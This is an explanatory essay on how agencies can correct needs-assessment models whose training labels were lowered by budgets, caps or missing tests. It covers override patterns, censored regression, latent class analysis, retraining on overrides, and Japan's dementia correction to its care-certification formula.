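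Rules can make it harder to override a tool in one direction than in the other. In Allegheny County, screeners needed a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating when a child had one of the highest foster-care scores. Even so, they investigated only 66% of those cases. In the bail study, pretrial officers also needed a supervisor's approval to recommend an override. They recommended one in about 8% of cases, nearly always to ask for detention. An officer who releases a dangerous person may end up in the news, while needless detention seldom attracts attention.

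Allegheny's rule made it harder to do less for a child, whereas care agencies tend to make it harder to do more. In the English council, for example, only decreases could skip the funding panel. Targets can also discourage overrides, as naviHealth's may have done.

The record of overrides can be heavily skewed when lowering a figure is easier than raising one. Suppose a model's figure is too low in 150 cases and too high in 50. Raising a figure takes a form and a panel hearing, so workers correct only 30% of the low ones, or 45 cases. Lowering one takes a click, so they correct 80% of the high ones, or 40 cases. The record then shows nearly as many reductions as increases, although the model's figure was too low three times as often as it was too high.

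| | Model too low | Model too high |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 150 | 50 |
| Share that workers override | 30% | 80% |
| Overrides on record | 45 | 40 |

A manager who saw 45 upward and 40 downward overrides would probably conclude that the model was about right. Nobody can calculate the top row from the bottom row without knowing the two percentages.

### Which overrides are informative

The reason for an override matters more than the number of overrides. Singh and colleagues distinguish five reasons, and their scheme can be adapted to home care.

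| Reason | Example | What it says about need |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | The husband who helps her is exhausted, and the form has no place for it | Good evidence about this person; may point to a missing feature |
| Different judgement of the same facts | The assessor thinks 10 hours is too few for anyone who can't wash alone | The most direct evidence of level error, if the budget has not shaped the assessor's standard |
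| Lack of time or staff | No carer works on Sundays, so she gets 8 hours | Evidence of a shortage, not of lower need |
| Local rule | The panel allows no more than 12 hours | None |
| Lack of skill or confidence | A new assessor passes the case to a specialist | Very little |

Staff seldom record why they override the model, so Singh and colleagues propose inferring the reason from patterns in the data. Asking staff would be simpler, but a worker may write "needs have changed" when the real reason is the budget.

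Upward overrides deserve the most weight where they are hardest to make. An assessor who fills in the form, argues with the panel and risks a manager's displeasure to get a woman 14 hours of care probably believes that she needs at least that much. If money is the main pressure on the assessor, 14 hours is a reasonable lower bound on the woman's need. A downward override in the same council could mean that she needs less or that the money has run out. Where providers earn more by providing more care, downward overrides are more credible than upward ones.

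A single override may be a mistake, and most of the bail judges did no better than random when choosing theirs. The evidence is stronger when many assessors independently raise the hours of the same kind of person, such as people with dementia who live alone, and when those who did not get the increase later came to more harm. Even then, the overrides show that the model gives this group too little but not by how much, because each assessor may have raised the hours only as far as the panel would accept.

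It would be most useful for workers to write down the hours a person needs before they see the model's figure, and to record separately the hours they expect the agency to fund. Allegheny's screeners already made a recommendation before running the tool. This order keeps workers from deferring to the model in their first estimate, and it produces a comparison for every case, including those in which nobody would have bothered to object. As with a blind reassessment, the estimates can still reflect the habits of people who have rationed care for years.

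## Correcting the model with better labels and override data

An agency can often improve its labels before it collects any overrides. It can fit the model to a different record, estimate how much a cap removed, or combine several imperfect records. These methods all depend on assumptions that the agency cannot confirm from the old labels.

### Training on what patients report

The hospital researchers who replaced cost with chronic conditions took their new label from medical records. A label can also come from the patients.

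An American research team tried this with knee arthritis. Radiologists grade its severity from X-rays, using a scale based on decades-old studies of white British patients. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. The team trained a neural network on 25,049 knee X-rays to predict how much pain each patient reported in that knee, then tested it on 1,295 other patients. The radiologists' grade accounted for 9% of the gap in pain between Black patients and others, while the network's score accounted for 43%. The network's only input was the X-ray, so much of the gap probably comes from visible damage that the old scale misses, rather than from stress or another cause outside the knee.

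The new label could change who gets surgery. The team simulated a rule that required both severe pain and a severe score. Replacing the grade with the network's score, while keeping the number of knees with severe scores the same, doubled the share of Black patients' knees that qualified, from 11% to 22%. The team did not test whether these patients would benefit from an operation. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade.

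A home-care agency could similarly ask people how many more hours they need and train a model on the answers. No funding panel would have cut those figures, but the budget can still affect them, because people may ask only for what they expect to get. For example, a woman might ask for 15 hours because a neighbour told her that nobody gets 20.

### Estimating what a cap removed

If the agency knows its cap, it can keep the old labels and change how the model treats them. Censored regression, also called Tobit regression, treats a record below the cap as an exact amount and a record at the cap as a minimum. The standard version assumes that need among people with the same features follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, where μ depends on the features. The fitting procedure chooses the values that make the records as likely as possible. With a cap of B, the likelihood of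 each record Y is

below the cap: φ((Y − μ) ÷ σ) ÷ σ

at the cap: 1 − Φ((B − μ) ÷ σ)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to its left.

Suppose a group of similar people has a cap of 25 hours, with half the records at the cap and 16% at 17 hours or below. If need follows a bell curve, its mean is 25 hours, because half the curve lies above the mean. Its standard deviation is 8 hours, because about 16% of the curve lies more than one standard deviation below the mean. Ordinary regression would predict the average of the records, 21.8 hours, which is 3.2 hours below the mean need that censored regression estimates.

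The corrected estimate depends heavily on the assumed bell curve, which implies that people above the cap need 31.4 hours on average. If they really need an average of 40, the group's mean is 29.3 hours and the corrected estimate is still 4.3 hours too low. The capped records could not show this difference.

The method also fails if the analyst does not know the cap. An analyst who believes the cap is 30 hours will find no records that high, treat every 25-hour package as an exact amount and get 21.8 again. Assuming a cap of 20 is safer, because the regression then treats everything from 20 upwards as "at least 20", which is true, and loses only precision. The method does not work if a council instead cuts every package by a fifth, because there is then no cap.

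The regression can also misestimate need when the cap itself depends on need. A council might stop home care at 15 hours for the people with the greatest needs because it would rather pay for a care home. A woman who needs 40 hours is then recorded as receiving 15. The regression treats her need only as at least 15 hours, so it assigns her the average for similar people above that amount, most of whom need far less than she does. If the council instead raises the cap for the neediest people, the regression can overestimate the needs of people who remain under the lower cap.

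### Combining several imperfect records

Guerdan and colleagues divide model building into measurement and prediction. In the measurement step, the developer decides how to combine the recorded labels, past decisions and other facts into an estimate of need. In the prediction step, the developer fits a model to that estimate. Tests on held-out cases check only the prediction step. A developer who fits a model directly to past care packages has also chosen a measurement model, one that assumes packages equal need.

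Latent class analysis is a measurement model that uses several proxies at once. For example, a council might want to know what share of people need more than 20 hours of care, and have three yes-or-no signs of it: a nurse's rating, a relative's report and a fall in the past year. Three signs can form eight patterns of answers, whose shares must add up to 100%, so the data provide seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the true share of people with high needs, how often each sign is positive for them, and how often each sign is negative for everyone else. The council can therefore normally solve for the true share without a perfect measure of need.

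This requires the signs' errors to be independent. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people have high needs, but 100 of them live alone and hide their difficulties, so all three signs miss them. If the signs never give a false alarm and miss the other 300 only at random, the data look exactly as they would if only 300 people had high needs, and the analysis will estimate 30% instead of 40%. A budget that lowers every sign together has the same effect, and adding a fourth sign with the same limitation would not help.

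Guerdan and colleagues also recommend the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment in which the developer imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asks what problems would remain. If perfect predictions of past packages would still leave people without enough care, a better algorithm cannot solve the problem.

### Filling in labels that nobody recorded

Some labels are missing because nobody tested or assessed the person. Chang and Wiens developed a method for datasets that count untested patients as healthy. It works in four steps:

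1. Fit a model of illness to the tested patients, and another that estimates each patient's chance of being tested.
2. Replace each untested patient's zero with a pseudo-label, which is the first model's estimate of their chance of illness.
3. Refit the illness model to the real labels and pseudo-labels, with a penalty if the predicted chance of illness multiplied by the chance of testing does not fit the original record.
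4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

In one set of simulations, the method typically scored 0.787 for ranking patients, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.657 for a model that treated the zeros as correct. A model trained only on tested patients scored higher, at 0.815, but in the worst case its performance differed more between groups. Chang and Wiens also used hospital records of 5,301 patients to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. About 90% of these patients had been tested, so the researchers could hide some results and still check predictions against them. In one such experiment, their method scored 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on the full labels.

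The method assumes that the features include everything that determines illness, and that a patient's group affects testing but has no further effect on illness once those features are known. It also needs some tested patients who resemble the untested ones. The scores measure ranking, so they do not show whether the predicted level of illness was right.

A council could adapt this approach to refused applicants recorded in its database as needing zero hours. But their pseudo-labels would come from the packages of similar people the council approved. If a cap had limited those packages, the pseudo-labels would also be too low.

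### Retraining on overrides

Overrides correct labels only where staff notice an error and act on it, although they seem to offer a more direct repair because they show what a worker thought the figure should have been. Suppose a model understates 1,000 similar cases by 10 hours each. Staff notice the error in 600 cases and override half of those, restoring the full 10 hours. The new training data have 300 corrected labels and 700 unchanged ones, so the average label rises by 3 hours and the retrained model is still 7 hours too low.

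If staff correct 30% of cases every time, the shortfall drops to 4.9 hours after the second retraining and 3.4 after the third. But smaller errors are harder to notice. If staff act only on gaps of at least 5 hours, the overrides stop after the second retraining and the model stays 4.9 hours too low.

A statistician might instead weight each override by the inverse of its probability. If that probability is 30%, each override counts as 3.33 cases, so the 300 corrections represent all 1,000 and the model recovers the full 10 hours. This treats the other 700 cases as errors that nobody corrected, whereas retraining without weights treats them as correct.

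| What is true of the 1,000 cases | Average shortfall | Recovered without weights | Recovered with a weight of 1 ÷ 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are 10 hours short; staff correct 300 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Only 300 are 10 hours short; staff correct them all | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| 500 are 4 hours short and 500 are 16 short; staff correct 50 and 250 | 10 | 4.2 | 14 |

The override records are identical in the first two rows, yet weighting gives the right correction in one and more than three times the true correction in the other. In the third row, staff are more likely to correct large errors, so the weighted model overshoots by 4 hours. Weighting would still work if the agency knew that staff correct 10% of the smaller errors and 50% of the larger ones. The agency can't learn those percentages from the overrides alone, because it doesn't know the size of the errors that staff didn't correct.

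Very rare overrides make the weights unstable. If the chance of an override is 1%, each one counts as 100 cases, including any that a worker made by mistake. If staff never override the model for some type of person, there are no override cases to weight for that type.

Where a panel's limit has held an override down, a censored regression could treat the worker's figure as a minimum.

### Learning from cases on which staff agree

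De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, propose learning from workers' decisions only where nearly all workers would decide the same way. In their example of a child-abuse hotline, the recorded outcome is entry to foster care, but screeners also want to investigate when a child is at risk and the family could get help at home.

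An agency's records usually contain only one worker's decision per case, so nobody can directly measure how often workers agree. The researchers fit a model that predicts the workers' decisions and look for cases in which it gives one decision a probability of, for example, at least 95%. That high probability could reflect the habits of a single worker who handles all the night calls, so they also estimate how much each prediction would change if any one worker's past cases counted slightly more. They drop the cases whose predictions depend heavily on one or a few workers. The workers' decision becomes the training label in the cases that remain, and all other cases keep the recorded outcome as their label.

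The researchers prove that the new labels are more accurate on average if workers' decisions, in the cases where they agree, are closer to the true goal than the recorded outcome is. On hotline data, they found high-risk cases that screeners recognised but the foster-care label missed, and their method significantly improved the model's precision for these cases. The method can also help where weighting is impossible because workers always make the decision that leaves the outcome unrecorded.

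Agreement among workers can't prove that they are right, as De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge. In home care, a budget limit is an especially likely cause of agreement. If assessors all trim their requests to the 12 hours a panel will accept, the method would treat 12 hours as expert knowledge. De-Arteaga and colleagues also allow the method to learn from agreement on just one of the two possible decisions, so a care agency could learn from consistent increases and ignore consistent refusals.

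This would still not help with the 1,000 cases above. Staff raised the figure in only 30% of them, far below the 95% threshold, so the old labels and the 10-hour shortfall would remain.

### Japan's committees and dementia

Japan has already revised a computer's assessment formula using the changes people made to its decisions. The country's long-term-care insurance, which began in April 2000, assesses each applicant twice. A computer first assigns a level of need based on a survey of what the person can do. A committee of health and welfare professionals then reads the surveyor's notes and a doctor's statement, and can raise or lower that level.

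The first judgement is an estimate of care time. Japan's health ministry describes in *On the Review Period for Care-Need Certification* (2024) how 74 survey items produce estimated minutes of care in eight areas, such as eating, moving about and using the toilet. In its example, a total of 93.2 minutes puts the person in care level 4, which runs from 90 to 110 minutes. Analysts derived the formula from time studies, much as Australia did for its care homes.

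*Revision of Long-term Care Needs Certification System* (Nishimura and Kawauchi, 2006) reports that critics said repeatedly, even before the insurance began, that the computer did not properly reflect dementia. They were mainly concerned about people with dementia who were still physically able. The health ministry's *Proposed Revision of the Indicator for Older People with Dementia and Unimpaired Motor Function* (2008) confirms that committees often raised these people's levels. This is good evidence that professionals thought the computer's levels were too low. It does not show how many minutes of care the computer missed, because the committees' opinions were not an independent measurement of care time.

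The ministry responded in 2003 with a new time study that paid more attention to dementia care, and with a correction learned from the committees' decisions. Analysts took about 50,000 cases from a 2001 trial and used the difference between the computer's level and the committee's level as the label. The features were 79 survey answers and parts of the doctor's statement. The analysts used discriminant analysis, a statistical method for sorting cases into groups, to predict which people a typical committee would move to a higher level. The computer then raised those people's levels itself and alerted the committee.

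Committee changes thus became training labels, and this approach had the same weakness as the unweighted method above. When the computer's level understated need and the committee didn't change it, the analysis counted that level as correct.

The formula also learned what accompanied an increase, which may differ from what takes up carers' time. *Changes to the First Judgement* (2006), a set of health ministry slides, lists the scores for people with an estimated care time under 32 minutes. Difficulty hearing adds at least 0.332, more than the 0.254 for seeing or hearing things that are not there. The slides also list survey answers that accompanied downward changes, so the ministry was studying overrides in both directions.

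Five years after the correction, committees still differed greatly in how often they raised the computer's care level. Among physically able people with dementia whom the computer had placed at about care level 1, the share raised ranged from 17.2% to 71.1% across figures for Kyoto, Sendai and the whole country. The ministry blamed its own correction because the automatic increase changed a person's level without changing the care minutes that committees were supposed to reason from. Committees therefore made up their own rules.

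For 2009 the ministry planned instead to add minutes equal to the difference between the midpoints of two levels. Someone moving from the 25–32 minute band to the 32–50 minute band would get 12.5 extra minutes. The health ministry's *Arrangements for Appropriate Certification of People with Dementia* (2008) lists the correction alongside two other safeguards: the dementia care already included in the time estimate and the committee's power to raise a level.

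Families and citizens' groups still thought the levels too low. In papers from the health ministry's Certification Survey Review Panel (2008), one group objected that the latest time study covered about 60 care facilities, although 70% of users received services at home. Care home residents seldom get near a stove, but a relative caring for someone at home may have to watch for fire all day. The city of Nagoya pointed out that the survey's answer options did not account for precautions against dementia symptoms, such as a daughter's efforts to keep her father from wandering.

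Japan is therefore a precedent for learning from overrides, but only a partial one for correcting labels that a shortage has lowered. Nishimura, an academic, and Kawauchi, a ministry official, say that the 2003 revision kept the basic method of estimating need from care time. If staff shortages had reduced the minutes of care recorded in the time studies, the dementia correction would have left most of that shortfall uncorrected.

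The committees' decisions may soon train more advanced models. A government reform plan from June 2024, set out in the health ministry's *On Care-Need Certification* (2025), calls for a trial of AI in the committees, with action due in the 2027 financial year. *Research to Develop a System That Uses Machine Learning to Assist Certification Committees* (Takahashi, 2026) reports on a project that examines when committees change the computer's level. If a committee sees a prediction of its own decision, it may follow that prediction, and its later decisions would then be less useful for correcting the model.

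### A retraining procedure

The random blind reassessments that can detect a shortfall can also supply labels to correct it. An agency that decides 10,000 home-care cases a year could proceed as follows.

1. **Write down the standard.** Assessors need to know what the hours are for.
2. **Reassess 600 randomly chosen people.** The second assessors work blind, as they would in an audit, and record the hours each person needs.
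3. **Set aside 300 of these cases as a test set.** Nobody uses them to fit or adjust the model, and nobody selects them because of an override.
4. **Use the other 300 to correct the level.** If people with a prediction of 10 hours need 11 on average, and people with a prediction of 20 need 27, the corrected figure is 1.6 × prediction − 5. Someone with a prediction of 15 would get 19.
5. **Log every override, upward or downward.** The log keeps the model's figure, the worker's estimate of need, the hours approved and the reason. Reductions for lack of staff should not become labels for need.
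6. **Estimate how often staff correct errors of each size.** The reassessed cases show which errors staff overrode and which they left alone, so the agency can calculate the weights that the override log could not supply.
7. **Retrain, then check the signed error on the test set.** The agency should do this for each band of predicted need as well as overall, although 300 cases will give only rough answers for the bands.

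If the differences between predictions and reassessments have a standard deviation of 12 hours, 300 cases are enough to estimate the average shortfall to within about 1.4 hours. They are much less informative about rare groups, because a group that makes up 1% of cases will appear about three times among the 300, compared with about 100 times in the full year's log. Overrides are most useful for these groups because they can show that the model lacks a feature that matters to them.

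A separate allocation model or rule should then decide how much of the estimated need the agency will fund. Japan partly separates these steps. Nishimura and Kawauchi explain that the level of need sets a ceiling on benefits without regard to family help, and that a care manager considers the family and home later, when drawing up the care plan. They argue that the ceiling should be high enough for someone in the worst home circumstances. An agency that records estimated need and funding separately can retrain its need model without mistaking last year's funding for need.

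### Drift, gaming and fixed budgets

Retraining on overrides could push allocations up indefinitely. If staff habitually add 2 hours to 30% of cases even when the model is right, each retraining without weights raises the average by 0.6 hours, and ten retrainings raise it by 6. The blind assessors do not see the model's figure, so their estimates should not rise with it, and the test set will show that the model has started to overestimate need. The assessors' own standards may change over the years, which the agency could check by asking them to rate the same written cases every year.

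Staff may also learn that today's overrides affect next year's budgets. A provider that employs its own assessors could gain by raising figures, and a manager under pressure could tell staff to log only reductions. Limiting the valid reasons for an override helps a little. The Japanese city of Matsuyama says in *Points to Check When Applying for a Change of Level* that committees may not alter the first judgement on grounds unrelated to care time, such as age or diagnosis alone. Randomly selecting cases for a second assessor is a stronger protection, because staff do not know which cases will be chosen. Managers can still manipulate the procedure by hiring strict assessors or lowering the standard.

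Better labels would give whoever sets the budget an estimate of the shortage. They would not increase the budget, and if past decisions cut everyone's care by the same percentage, they would not change anyone's share of a fixed budget either.

Some agencies may not want that estimate. English councils must meet the eligible needs they identify, so recording a higher need can increase what they have to spend. The second assessors should therefore work for a body that does not pay for the care.
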